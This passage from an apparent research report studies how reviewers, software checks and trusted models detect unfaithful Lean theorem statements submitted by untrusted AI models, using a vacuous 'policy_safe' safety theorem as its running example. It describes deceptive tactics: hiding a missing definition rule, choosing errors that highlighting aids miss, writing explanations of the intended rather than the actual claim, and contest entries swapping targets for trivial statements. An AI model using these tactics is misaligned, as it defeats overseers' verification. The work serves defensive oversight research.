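| Longer statement, same time limit | Lower detection once time runs out | Lower detection | Lower detection if the reader runs out of time |
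| Deeper error, same length | Same detection | Same detection | No detection below the stopping point |

The time limit forces a fixed time budget on everyone, so it cannot show whether reviewers would otherwise keep to one or give every element the same care. It is meant to show how detection depends on time per element. The experimenters could then use this relationship to predict how well reviewers with unlimited time would do, given how long they chose to spend. If those reviewers did worse on long statements than predicted, length would have an effect of its own, perhaps because longer statements are harder to hold in memory. In that case, paying reviewers to take longer would not fully solve the problem.

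Recording which definitions each person opens would test the stopping model more directly, since it would distinguish errors the reviewer never saw from errors they read but missed. Software can do this by hiding each definition until the reviewer clicks its name. But having to click might discourage people from looking, so a comparison group should see the whole file at once.

Each reviewer should check statements of several lengths, because reviewers and documents differ so much that comparisons between groups would need very large samples. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) lists software inspections that found between 8.5 and 92.7 per cent of defects, with a median of 30. But no reviewer should see the same error twice, because a person who has spotted one missing starting rule will look for the next. The experimenters would need several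 errors of similar difficulty, and would have to rotate them so that some reviewers see each error at each length and depth.

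## What can comparing two statements reveal?

A reviewer who has a trusted version of a statement can check whether a submitted version agrees with it, without working out from scratch what either one means. For long statements this could save most of the reading, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. But different ways of comparing statements give different results for `policy_safe`, the vacuous theorem about an AI agent's policy.

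### Comparing text and compiled code

Suppose a developer keeps a reference file in which `Reachable` has both of its rules, and an AI model returns a file with the same theorem line but without the starting rule. A text diff, which marks the lines where two files differ, shows nothing if the developer compares only the theorem lines or forgets to include a separate file that contains the definition. A diff of every file marks the missing rule, but it also marks every added comment and harmless rewording, such as `Forbidden s → False` in place of `¬ Forbidden s`, which means the same in Lean. If the model has reorganized the code, the missing rule could be one marked line among hundreds.

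Even identical text can have different meanings. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example along these lines:

```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes `+` stand for multiplication, so the theorem means 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's commands for displaying a theorem still print `1 + 0 = 0`, and the file passes a tool that rechecks it with the kernel.

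Rute wanted an official tool that would compare a submission with a reference, and the Lean FRO has since built one, Comparator. It takes a trusted "challenge" file, which contains the theorem without a proof, and an untrusted "solution" file. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, it compiles both files and checks that the theorem, and every declaration its statement relies on, is the same in both. It then checks the axioms and runs the kernel on the solution. Comments and layout don't affect the result, because they disappear when Lean compiles a file, but a redefined `+` does. Comparator would also reject `policy_safe`, because its statement relies on `Reachable`, which has different rules in the two versions.

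All of this assumes the challenge file is right. The documentation warns users not to compile the solution beforehand, because compiling untrusted Lean code can run other programs that might alter the challenge file.

Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in. Comparator can check that the definition has the expected name and type, but not that it means the right thing. If the developer left `Reachable` open, the solver could define it as false for every state, and Comparator would accept the result. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver supplies a definition.

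### How much rewording to allow

Comparator's developer, Henrik Böving, confirms in the forum discussion *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) that the comparison is syntactic, meaning that the compiled statements must have the same form. A submission with `Forbidden s → False` would fail. This causes an honest author little trouble if the challenge file exists from the start, because they can copy its wording. In the benchmark in Reservoir's *lean eval*, for example, solvers write the proof in their own files and don't change the statement file. Strictness is more of a problem when someone writes the reference after the submission.

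Definitional equality allows more differences. Two expressions are definitionally equal if Lean can turn them into the same expression by unfolding definitions and carrying out computations. Lean unfolds `¬ Forbidden s` to `Forbidden s → False`, so this check accepts that rewording. It would reject `∀ s, Forbidden s → ¬ Reachable s` because unfolding doesn't change the order of the conditions, even though "no forbidden state is reachable" means the same as "no reachable state is forbidden". Lean also treats two separate `inductive` definitions as different even if their rules are identical, so the check would reject a faithful copy of `Reachable` under a new name along with the faulty version.

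Checking for a proof of equivalence allows more variation between the statements. A program tries to prove each statement from the other and accepts the submission if it succeeds in both directions. BEq and BEq+ do this with Lean's automated proof steps. BEq+ comes from the same paper as ProofNetVerif, the set of labelled formalizations. The two orderings of the safety claim are easy to prove equivalent. In harder cases, the program may fail to find a proof that exists and then reject a faithful statement.

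A more powerful prover would find more of these proofs, but it could also make the check worse, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent. If the policy is safe, a strong prover might prove this from scratch, and the check would then accept the vacuous theorem as equivalent to the real one. A weak prover would fail to find that proof, so the check would rightly reject the submission.

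The table shows the result of each check on two harmless rewordings and on the missing rule. In every row but the first, the check covers the definitions as well as the theorem line.

| Check | `¬ Forbidden s` becomes `Forbidden s → False` | Conditions in the other order | Starting rule missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text diff, theorem line only | Flags | Flags | Misses |
| Text diff, every file | Flags | Flags | Flags |
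| Comparator | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Definitional equality | Accepts | Flags | Flags |
| Proof of equivalence | Accepts | Accepts | Flags, unless it can prove the real theorem |

Software makes most of these comparisons unaided, but a person has to interpret a text diff. The experiments on robot specifications and code review did not test whether a diff helps people catch wrong formal statements. A diff might make reviewers miss errors if they see that the theorem lines match and stop looking. A test would need statements whose theorem lines match but whose definitions differ, with harmless rewordings as controls.

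### Testing a definition without a reference

Without a reference, a reviewer can still list facts that a correct definition should satisfy and ask for proofs of them. For `Reachable`, two facts are obvious:

- The initial state is reachable (`Reachable init`).
- If the policy can move from a reachable state to another state, that state is reachable too.

The faulty definition passes the second test, which restates the definition's only rule, but fails the first because no proof of `Reachable init` exists.

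If the model proves both facts, the reviewer doesn't need to read the definition of `Reachable`. The initial state is reachable by the first fact, and every state the policy can get to from there is reachable by the second. The definition might also include states the policy never gets to, but that would only make the theorem cover more than intended, which does no harm. These two short tests could save the reviewer a lot of reading when the definition is nested several layers down.

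The tests have to suit how the theorem uses the definition. In `policy_safe`, `Forbidden` also needs to be broad enough, so a useful test checks that every state in which the agent has switched off its logging is forbidden. For a theorem that a good state is reachable, the danger would be a definition of reachability that is too broad rather than too narrow. A definition that made every state reachable would pass both tests above but make the theorem worthless.

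It also matters who proves the tests. A failed attempt may mean that the proof is hard or that the definition is wrong, as it did for Feng and colleagues' agents. A reviewer who makes the untrusted model supply the proofs doesn't have to work out which, and can refuse the submission until the proofs arrive. But the reviewer should choose the tests, since the model could pick ones that its definition passes.

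### Auxiliary theorems in SHADOWBENCH

The best evidence on test theorems comes from *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 178 problems from postgraduate and research mathematics. An AI system reads a theorem and its proof in ordinary language and must write both in Lean. Auxiliary theorems, called shadows, then test whether the formal statement correctly expresses the original theorem.

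For example, if the intended theorem is "A implies both B and C", its shadows could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". In the forward check, the submitted theorem has to imply each shadow, which catches statements that are too weak. In the backward check, the shadows together have to imply the submitted theorem, which catches statements that are too strong. A submission passes only if Lean accepts its proof and it passes every check in both directions.

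The safety theorem has a natural pair of shadows too. One is that the initial state is not forbidden, and the other is that no move from a reachable state leads to a forbidden one. Together they imply the full theorem, because every reachable state is either the initial state or the result of such a move. The forward check for the first shadow would be a short, fixed proof:

```lean
example : ¬ Forbidden init :=
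  policy_safe init Reachable.start
```

This check applies the submitted theorem to the initial state, using the rule that makes that state reachable. The faulty file has no such rule, so Lean rejects the check. The proof has to be fixed in advance for the same reason that an equivalence checker shouldn't be too powerful. A strong prover could show that the initial state isn't forbidden without using `policy_safe`, so the faulty theorem would pass.

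SHADOWBENCH still needs a reference formalization of each problem, which the team first wrote or collected. An AI model then drafted shadows from the reference, and Lean confirmed that they were jointly equivalent to it. The first attempt worked for 85 per cent of the problems, and an expert guided the revision of the rest. The checks took an average of about ten minutes per problem to build and can be used to test any number of submissions.

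To measure error rates, two mathematicians judged 242 statements that six AI agent set-ups had submitted with proofs that compiled. They approved 43. Nobody had planted the errors in the other 199, but they resemble a deceptive model's errors in that Lean had not detected them. The counts below were calculated from the precision and recall that Han and colleagues report for each automatic check.

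| Check | Wrong statements rejected (of 199) | Faithful statements rejected (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of wording with the reference (BLEU) | 104 (52%) | 14 (33%) |
| Proof of equivalence (BEq+) | 187 (94%) | 35 (81%) |
| Shadows | 199 (100%) | 3 (7%) |

BEq+ has a high detection rate mainly because it rejected 222 of the 242 statements, and it still accepted 12 wrong ones. A vote among three AI models rejected even more of the faithful statements than BEq+ did. Han and colleagues say BEq+'s precision is limited because it compares only the final theorem and ignores the definitions submitted with it. A reviewer who did the same would miss the fault in `policy_safe`. On ProofNet's shorter exercises, where definitions matter less, BEq+ wrongly rejected 25 of 72 faithful statements, while the shadows made no mistakes.

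The shadows' three false alarms all came from submissions that named their definitions differently from the reference or left some out. With only 43 faithful statements, the Wilson interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 2 to 19 per cent.

One of the paper's examples may be another false alarm. The problem concerns integrals in which a function with values in a complex vector space is multiplied by the exponential of a real number. The AI's version is about real vector spaces and allows a wider choice of measures. Han and colleagues call it a weakening, but the intended result appears to follow from it, because every complex vector space is also a real one and the exponential of a real number is real. The mathematicians' 242 verdicts did not cover the AI system that wrote this version.

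The shadows caught an error much like the one in `Reachable`. In algebraic geometry, a map is projective if, roughly, its source fits inside a projective space over its target. The problem was to prove that every projective map is proper, which is a weaker property. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both defined "projective" to mean "proper", so the theorem was true by definition and Lean accepted it. One shadow required a projective map to have the embedding into projective space, which the models' definition could not provide.

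These results depend on keeping the checks secret. Han and colleagues hide them from the systems being tested, because a model that could see the shadows might write a statement to satisfy them instead of expressing the original problem. In a public contest based on an early version of the benchmark, many low-scoring entries replaced the target with a trivial statement that compiled but failed the hidden checks.

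### Asking about a concrete case

A reviewer who can't read Lean may still know how the system should behave. If two candidate statements give different verdicts on a concrete case, software can present that case and let the reviewer choose the right verdict. For the two versions of the safety theorem, the question could be: "The agent's first action switches off its own logging. Should this policy count as safe?" Only the faulty theorem holds for such a policy, so answering "no" rules it out.

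Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, use such questions in Monty, a tool that turns English descriptions of Java code into assertions a computer can test. An AI model writes five candidate assertions. Monty tests them against the code and scores how well each matches the English. It then takes the highest-scoring candidate that passed the tests and the highest-scoring one that failed, and searches for a case where the two give different results. In one example, the description is that a newly inserted item should be at the chosen position in a list. The two candidates differ only when the item is `null`, Java's marker for a missing object, so Monty's question is about that case.

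Such questions were rare. In 15 of 541 tasks with the model GPT-oss, Monty produced a question and at least one of its two candidates was correct. It chose a correct one in 13 of those 15. The researchers simulated the user's answers with a program that ran the known correct assertion on each case.

The program in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) compares formulas through a series of questions. It starts with all the temporal logic formulas up to a certain size that fit a few labelled examples. It picks two that disagree, finds a sequence of events that only one of them allows, and asks the user whether the sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates every formula that conflicts with it. For a delivery robot, one candidate requires that a delivery follows every pickup, and another also forbids picking up anything else in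 between. Only the first candidate allows the sequence pickup, pickup, delivery, so it is eliminated when the user rejects that sequence.

In experiments with 36 target formulas, the program always found the target when it compared all the remaining candidates, up to 5.1 million of them. After ten initial examples, it needed 6.2 more answers on average, or 2.5 when it asked only about sequences that could occur in a given environment. Again, a program simulated the user, so every answer was correct. A real user who gave one wrong answer would permanently eliminate the right formula. People might still do better with these questions than with the formulas in Greenman and colleagues' study, because they only have to decide whether some behaviour is acceptable. Neither of the two newer studies tested this.

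To use the method on a single submitted theorem, a reviewer needs a second statement to compare it with. Another AI model could write one from the plain-language description, but the two models might make the same mistake, as the Claude models did with "projective". Their statements would then agree on every case, leaving the reviewer with no question to answer. Some theorems also have no cases to ask about. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a claim about one particular function, while the safety theorem can be tried on different policies.

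### Should people write the statements themselves?

A simple safeguard is to have trusted people write the main statement and let the AI write only the proof. Rute argues in *A better Lean checker* that this reference statement should be independent of the solution, and that people should test it extensively and ideally inspect its compiled form. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Rute calls for challenge files for many open problems, so that anyone who claims a proof has a fixed statement to prove.

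This prevents an AI model from tampering with the statement, but people can still get the statement wrong. Five mathematicians reviewed SHADOWBENCH's references, and the team still had to withdraw a problem because its reference statement was wrong. In the discussion of Comparator, Rute himself expects that many challenge files will contain errors, and that people will often want to check proofs that have no challenge file.

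Without a challenge file, a reviewer could extract the theorem and its definitions from the solution and read only those. Böving warns that generating challenge files automatically from an AI's work is "an easy trap". A file extracted from the `policy_safe` submission would contain the faulty `Reachable`, and Comparator would correctly report that the submission matches it. Extraction leaves the reviewer less to read, but someone still has to notice that `Reachable` is missing a rule.

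New theory is a harder case because it needs definitions that nobody has yet written. In the discussion of unsolved problems, Timothy Chow distinguishes famous conjectures from "random" lemmas in preprints. He thinks an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version of such a lemma matches the one in the paper. Even well-known problems can need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Joseph Myers points out in the same thread that FormalConjectures had over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files that were not yet in Mathlib. He adds that some of the definitions may need more lemmas to show that they are correct, just as we can test `Reachable` with facts it should satisfy.

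Sometimes a person can avoid a new definition by stating the result in older terms. Rute suggests writing the theorem again independently and using the submitted solution to prove the new version. For the safety theorem, the developer could leave out `Reachable` and describe a path through the system:

```lean
theorem safe (n : ℕ) (path : ℕ → State)
    (h0 : path 0 = init)
    (hs : ∀ i < n, step (path i) (path (i + 1))) :
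    ¬ Forbidden (path n) := by sorry
```

In words, if a path starts at the initial state and each of its first *n* steps is a move the policy can make, then the state it ends in is not forbidden. The model can use any definition of `Reachable` in its proof of this theorem. With the faulty definition, `policy_safe` would not help in the proof, because the model could never show that the end of a path is reachable.

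To do the same for a theorem about corrigible agents, someone would first have to decide which older terms capture corrigibility. They could begin with tests, such as situations in which a corrigible agent must accept shutdown, and require the model to prove that its definition satisfies them. A definition could pass every test and still be wrong in a situation nobody thought to include.

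## Do highlighting and plain-language translation help the reader?

A reviewer without a reference statement must read the submitted one, along with any new definitions it relies on. Software can help by translating the Lean into ordinary language, linking each name to its definition, or marking suspicious passages. Nobody appears to have tested these aids on planted errors in theorem statements. In the closest study, students who read plain-language versions of their own proof steps noticed 83 per cent of the mistranslations. The best evidence on marking passages comes from code review and mammogram reading, where marks help people find the problems they flag but can draw attention away from the rest.

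### What a translation can leave out

Back-translation restates a formal statement in ordinary language so that a reader can compare it with the intended claim. For `policy_safe`, the theorem line becomes "no reachable state is forbidden". This is accurate, and it is also what the developer hoped to prove. The translation also has to cover the faulty definition of `Reachable`. A literal version would be "a state is reachable if the policy can move to it from a reachable state". Many readers would accept this, because it is true of reachability in the ordinary sense. They would be more likely to notice the error if the translation added that no state is reachable under this definition. To add that, the translator has to work out what the definition implies.

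Ordinary language can also hide details that matter in Lean. The line `IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5` is false because Lean drops the remainders in both divisions, but it naturally translates to the true sentence "5 is the smallest whole number *n* for which 1/2 is less than *n*/9". A reader who saw only the translation could not find the mistake.

People in the capture-the-flag experiment tended to prefer English text to raw formulas, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. This isn't surprising, since a rule with a loophole still has the loophole when it is translated into English.

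### Students checking their own proof steps

*LeanSide* is a system for students who don't know Lean but want to check their linear algebra proofs. A student writes a proof in the usual words and symbols. AI models translate each step into a Lean statement and try to prove it. Another module then translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and the student sees this translation beside the original step.

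Researchers asked 23 students whether each translated step was what they had meant. They compared the students' answers with the judgements of two researchers who knew the course, and the instructor settled disagreements. Students agreed with these experts on 87 per cent of the faithful steps and 83 per cent of the unfaithful ones. In a planted-error test, this would be a detection rate of 83 per cent and a false alarm rate of 13 per cent, giving a *d′* of about 2.1.

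The 83 per cent detection rate is based on few errors. The experts found 40 unfaithful steps, 18 among the 1,038 steps in which the student's mathematics was correct and 22 among the 117 in which it was wrong. The rate could cover all 40, which would mean about seven misses, or only the 18, which would mean three. The team describes only three cases in which a student failed to notice an unfaithful step. The Wilson interval is 68 to 91 per cent for 33 out of 40, and 61 to 94 per cent for 15 out of 18. Several steps came from the same student, so the real uncertainty is larger.

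If the two rates applied to all 1,155 steps, fewer than one flag in five would have been right, because so few of the steps were unfaithful.

The students had an easier task than someone reviewing an AI's theorem. They judged translations of their own reasoning, so they already knew the intended meaning. The mathematics came from their course, the steps were short, and a researcher prompted them to check each one.

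The errors were also accidental, and many were easy to see. In 12 cases, the student made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose (which swaps a matrix's rows and columns), and the system silently corrected it because Lean would not accept the step otherwise. The translated formula then looked different from what the student had written. In 11 of the revisions the team analysed, students found their own mistakes by noticing such a difference. Someone trying to deceive a reviewer would avoid differences this obvious.

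The three recorded misses usually happened when the system had proved the unfaithful version of a step and marked it green. Students concentrated on the grey steps with error messages and looked less closely at the green ones. This is a particular problem when reviewing submitted theorems, since a proof assistant would mark all of them green.

To counter this, *LeanSide* requires students to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step before handing in the assignment. Most students did this only after fixing all the error messages. The team considered asking for this before showing whether Lean had accepted the step, but thought it would be tedious and slow. That objection is reasonable for homework with dozens of steps, but a few extra minutes would be a small burden for a single theorem that people will rely on.

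A faithful translation can also make a trivial step look substantial. One student learned from the comments in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0, which was not the reason the student intended. However, 20 of the 23 students said that knowing the code existed was useful but reading it gave them no further information they needed.

### Trying examples and following links

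A reader can also test a statement on particular values. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) links a written proof to an AI-generated Lean version that runs in the background. The reader picks a number with a slider, and the display shows each step worked out for that number. If the number violates one of the theorem's assumptions, the display marks the step that fails. Clicking on a fact shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

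Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with a written proof and the Gemini chatbot. They then answered questions from memory. On a scale from 0 to 3, their answers averaged 2.59 after using the tool and 1.67 after using the chatbot. In blind comparisons of the students' descriptions of the proofs, an instructor preferred those written with the tool 78 per cent of the time for one task and 90 per cent for the other. The tool made no significant difference when students reordered scrambled proof steps.

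Students tried an average of 10.8 examples with the tool but sent the chatbot only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues think the speed of trying examples may explain much of the benefit. The study had no group that read the proofs without aid, so it shows an advantage over a chatbot rather than over plain text.

The experiment measured students' understanding of correct theorems, not their ability to find faulty ones, but some of their habits would help with that too. Of the 12 students whose sessions the team could analyse, nine used the slider to try values that broke the theorem's assumptions. A reviewer who tried different values of *n* in the 1/2 < *n*/9 problem would soon find the error, because Lean would report that the inequality is false at the supposed answer, *n* = 5.

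Dependency links would help less with `policy_safe`. They could take a reviewer straight from the theorem to the definition of `Reachable`, which matters when the definition is several layers down. But the reviewer would still see the same plausible rule and have to notice that another is missing. An inaccurate link could keep the reviewer from reaching the definition at all. In one of the study's proofs, the software correctly recovered 19 of the 22 dependencies. Kambhamettu and colleagues say that analysing Lean's own record of the proof would be more reliable than their prototype's method, which has an AI agent compare successive steps.

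They also warn that readers may trust incorrect worked examples too much because a formal proof backs them. The tool's text and its Lean code can disagree, since AI models write the Lean and link it to the text. A reviewer using such a tool would need to know whether the display is based on the text or the code.

### Errors inside and outside the marks

Highlighting tells the reader where to look, so its effect depends on where the errors are. Suppose an aid marks 70 per cent of the errors in a set of statements. Readers catch 90 per cent of the marked errors and 40 per cent of the unmarked ones. Their overall detection rate is

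0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 63% + 12% = 75%

If readers would catch 60 per cent of the errors without the aid and 75 per cent with it, the aid improves their performance by 15 percentage points. But if the aid marks none of the errors and readers still rely on it, they catch only 40 per cent, 20 points fewer than without it.

| Share of errors the aid marks | Detection rate with the aid | Change from 60% unaided |
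|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +30 points |
| 70% | 75% | +15 points |
| 40% | 60% | None |
| 0% | 40% | −20 points |

With these numbers, the aid has to mark more than 40 per cent of the errors to be worth using. An untrusted model that knew which errors the aid tends to miss could choose those, and the reviewers would then be in the situation shown in the bottom row, even if the aid had done well in testing.

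A low detection rate for unmarked errors could mean that the marks distracted readers, or that the aid marked the easy errors and left the hard ones. If readers would have caught only 40 per cent of the unmarked errors without the aid, the aid did no harm. To tell these explanations apart, a study has to compare detection of the same errors with and without the aid.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers to review them. Developers did some reviews unaided and began others with comments from GPT-4, each attached to a place in the code. The comments identified 42 per cent of the planted issues on average. Developers found a median of 50 per cent of the issues both with and without the comments.

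These figures imply that developers who were given GPT-4's comments found few of the issues it had missed. If they kept every correct comment, they found about one in seven of the missed issues (8 of 58 percentage points). If they kept 89 per cent of the correct comments, as they did of GPT-4's comments in general, they found just over one in five. Both estimates are rough because they combine an average with a median, and the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. But the comments also seem to have narrowed the search. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from GPT-4's comments covered 371.

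In a third set of reviews, the starting comments named every planted issue, and developers usually reported all the issues. The developers were told that a computer wrote the comments, but the researchers wrote them and used ChatGPT only to rephrase them. Developers still did not save a significant amount of time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

The study was too small to rule out that GPT-4's comments halved or doubled the odds of finding an issue. Only about 14 of the 48 issues affected what the program did, and the rest were problems such as duplicated code or poor documentation. Current models would probably name more of the issues than GPT-4 did, which would raise the overall rate of finding issues without necessarily making people search the rest of the code more carefully.

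*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlighting more directly. Thirty programmers corrected short pieces of faulty code written by Codex, an early AI coding model. In one condition, the display highlighted the tokens (words and symbols) that other programmers had most often changed when correcting the same code. Participants edited 65 per cent of these tokens when they were highlighted and 47 per cent when they were not.

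Participants edited 13 per cent of the tokens outside the highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that this is significantly lower than the 21 per cent of all tokens that people edited when nothing was highlighted. But the 21 per cent includes the tokens that would have been highlighted, which people edit often even without highlights. The study's averages imply that these tokens made up about 23 per cent of the code. If they are excluded, the rate without highlights is also about 13 per cent. The highlights therefore seem to have increased editing where they appeared without reducing it elsewhere.

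This is weaker evidence of distraction than the code-review study provides. Editing also differs from finding errors, since most unmarked tokens were correct and needed no change. The programmers' code passed 50 per cent of its tests with these highlights and 38 per cent without any, a difference that chance could explain.

In one task, a well-placed highlight may have misled some people. The program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, and the highlight marked an unwanted zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass every supplied test but left it wrong in one unusual case. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted the incomplete fix, compared with two of the 11 who saw none. These numbers are too small to show that the highlight caused the difference.

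### Reading before seeing the marks

Radiologists have used computer-generated marks for much longer than programmers have. The software examines a mammogram and marks areas that might contain a cancer. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, an older review, cites a study in which the software marked 40 of 49 cancers and radiologists found 41 without the marks. With the marks, they found eight more, an increase of 19.5 per cent. Radiologists rejected 97.4 per cent of the marks, so an aid can be useful even when nearly all of its marks are false. However, the share of women called back for further tests rose from 6.5 to 7.7 per cent. The 49 cancers appear to be only those that the software or the radiologists found, so the study can't show how many both missed.

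A wrong mark can draw attention to the wrong place, and it can also lead people to misjudge what they do find. In one experiment reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer they had found for a harmless mass when the software had marked something else. The same laboratory has seen this effect in some of its experiments but not in others. In a theorem review, the equivalent would be noticing that `Reachable` has only one rule but deciding that this must be fine because the aid has marked a different line.

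*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing marks with the image and showing them only after people had searched it. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, and raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to use the marks, they seldom used them. The US Food and Drug Administration had already required radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before seeing the marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

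Tufano and colleagues similarly suggest showing an AI's comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. A theorem reviewer who knows Lean could read the code, record a verdict and any doubts, and then open the translation and the marks. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean would need the translation from the start, but could still finish reading it before seeing any marks.

### Who produces the translation and the marks

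Suppose the AI model that submitted `policy_safe` also wrote its explanation. The explanation could define a reachable state as the initial state or any state the policy can get to from it. The developer wanted this definition, so a reviewer who compared the explanation with the intended claim would find that they match, even though the Lean file lacks the starting rule. An untrusted model can describe the intended claim instead of the written one, and a clearer explanation would make the deception more effective.

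The translation therefore has to come from an independent source that works from the Lean code. In *LeanSide*, the module that translates Lean back into ordinary language receives the code and any error message but never the student's proof, so it can't simply repeat what the student meant. The translation back from Lean was still wrong in four of the 40 unfaithful cases.

Even a translator that sees only the Lean can pick up the intended meaning from names and comments. A language model that reads `Reachable` may supply the usual definition and overlook the missing rule, as a person might. Before translation, a program could delete the comments and give neutral names to the submission's new definitions. The translation of `policy_safe` would then be "no state with property P is forbidden, and a state has property P if the policy can move to it from a state with property P". This is less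 pleasant to read, but it may prompt the reader to ask which state has property P in the first place. Mathlib's own definitions could keep their names, since people have already reviewed them.

Highlights also need an independent source. Vasconcelos and colleagues also highlighted the tokens to which Codex itself had given a low probability, but this gave no benefit over code without highlights. The highlights often fell on correct code, such as function names, because a model that could choose many reasonable names gives each a low probability. They would be even less useful against deliberate errors, because a model can give a high probability to a line it chose to deceive the reader. The more helpful highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, which nobody will have done for a new theorem.

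Experimenters can test a translator before involving any reviewers by giving it the faithful and altered versions of a statement and checking whether the translations differ at the point of the alteration. If the translations are the same, no one reading only the translations could distinguish the two versions. So if a translator reveals 70 per cent of the alterations, readers who rely on it can notice at most 70 per cent of them.

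Experimenters could test highlighting with a design borrowed from *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review. It showed the same code to some people with a label attributing it to a fictional AI tool and to others without the label. In a test on theorem statements, one group of reviewers would see a planted error highlighted, a second would see the same error unhighlighted in a statement with highlighting elsewhere, and a third would see the statement with no highlighting at all. Comparing the last two groups would show whether highlighting elsewhere makes people overlook an error they would otherwise have caught.

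## Can a trusted model do the reviewing?

A trusted model is an AI model, usually a weaker one, that people believe is not trying to deceive them. It can review thousands of formal statements cheaply. Researchers have tested such models, but not people, on planted errors in theorem statements. In the largest test available, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 85 per cent of the planted errors, but it also wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the faithful statements.

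### How a model reviews a statement

In a direct comparison, a model reads the claim in ordinary language beside the Lean code and judges whether they mean the same thing. The instructions affect the verdict. *Beyond Compilation* told its judges to overlook small implementation details but reject any definition that is only an empty placeholder, such as one that makes a property true of everything.

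In a blind back-translation, one model translates the Lean into ordinary language without seeing the claim, and a model then compares the translation with the claim. The translation can hide an error, for example by omitting that the divisions in 1/2 < *n*/9 drop remainders.

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods in Theo, a system of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. Its Faithfulness Judge makes two direct comparisons and two blind ones, using a different model for each comparison in a pair. A program first strips the comments from the code, though suggestive names like `Reachable` would remain. Each check lists any assumptions the Lean version adds or omits. A final agent decides whether each reported discrepancy is real, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the statement.

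The final agent can dismiss a correct objection, so this is less strict than it sounds. If the four checks together detect 95 per cent of errors and the final agent confirms 85 per cent of those, the system catches about 81 per cent. At that confirmation rate, adding more checks could not raise the total above 85 per cent.

Theo also tests new definitions by having one agent list facts that they should satisfy and another try to prove them. For `Reachable`, a failed proof could reveal the missing rule even if every model that reads the definition overlooks it. But an agent chooses the facts, so it could leave out the one whose proof would fail.

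### What 91.5 per cent agreement means

*Beyond Compilation* uses a simpler panel, in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each grade a Lean statement from 0 to 10. The panel accepts the statement if it compiles and both grades are at least 9. Three people judged 59 translations that Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, produced from textbook statements. The panel agreed with the majority of the three on 54 of them (91.5 per cent). These translations had no planted errors.

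High agreement with human judges doesn't imply a high detection rate. Six of the 59 translations didn't compile, so the panel rejected them automatically. Of the other 53, the human majority judged 47 faithful and six unfaithful. The panel rejected four of those six, a detection rate of 67 per cent, with a Wilson interval from 30 to 90. A reviewer that accepted everything that compiled would have detected none of the six but still agreed with the human majority on 53 of the 59 translations, or 90 per cent.

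The panel accepted one in three of Aristotle's unfaithful translations and rejected only three of the 47 faithful ones. According to the paper, the panel "rarely accepts an unfaithful output" and is more likely to reject a faithful one. Of the 46 translations it accepted, 44 were faithful, but this is largely because most of Aristotle's translations were faithful to begin with. For someone worried about deception, the share of unfaithful translations that the panel accepts is more useful.

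With so few errors, individual labels matter. One of the two errors the panel missed is debatable. The textbook problem is to prove that a certain map is an injective homomorphism, while the Lean statement covers only injectivity, because Mathlib's type for the map already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two of the three people rejected the statement. In another case, both models and two of the three people accepted a statement that a later check in Lean showed to be unfaithful. It assumes `HasSum`, which for a series of real numbers requires absolute convergence, while the textbook doesn't. This extra hypothesis makes the theorem weaker, so the statement could be proved without exposing the error. If we correct both labels, the panel still catches four errors out of six.

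The same paper provides a larger sample, and so a better estimate, in the 198 compiling translations by its own AI agent. People read all 67 that the panel rejected and judged 54 of them unfaithful. An expert read 70 of the 131 that the panel accepted and found three unfaithful, which suggests about six among all 131. The panel therefore caught about 54 of 60 errors (91 per cent) and rejected about 13 of 138 faithful statements (9 per cent), for a *d′* of about 2.6. Because the expert read only a sample, the detection rate could plausibly be from 78 to 96 per cent.

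This is a good result, but the agent had instructions not to invent new definitions, so the sample is weak evidence about errors in submitted definitions, like the one in `Reachable`. GPT-5.2 also ran the agent and was one of the two judges, so it was grading its own work.

### Planted errors in theorem statements

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 plant errors in Lean statements they took to be faithful. They gave it a list of 28 error types and asked for mistakes a person could plausibly make. Every altered statement had to compile, and the same model then checked what type of error each contained. The test set has 5,251 altered statements and 1,779 faithful ones. The table gives the published detection rates, with false alarm rates and *d′* calculated from the published precision and recall.

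| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B, trained on the same kind of errors | 84% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 23% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81% | 28% | 1.5 |
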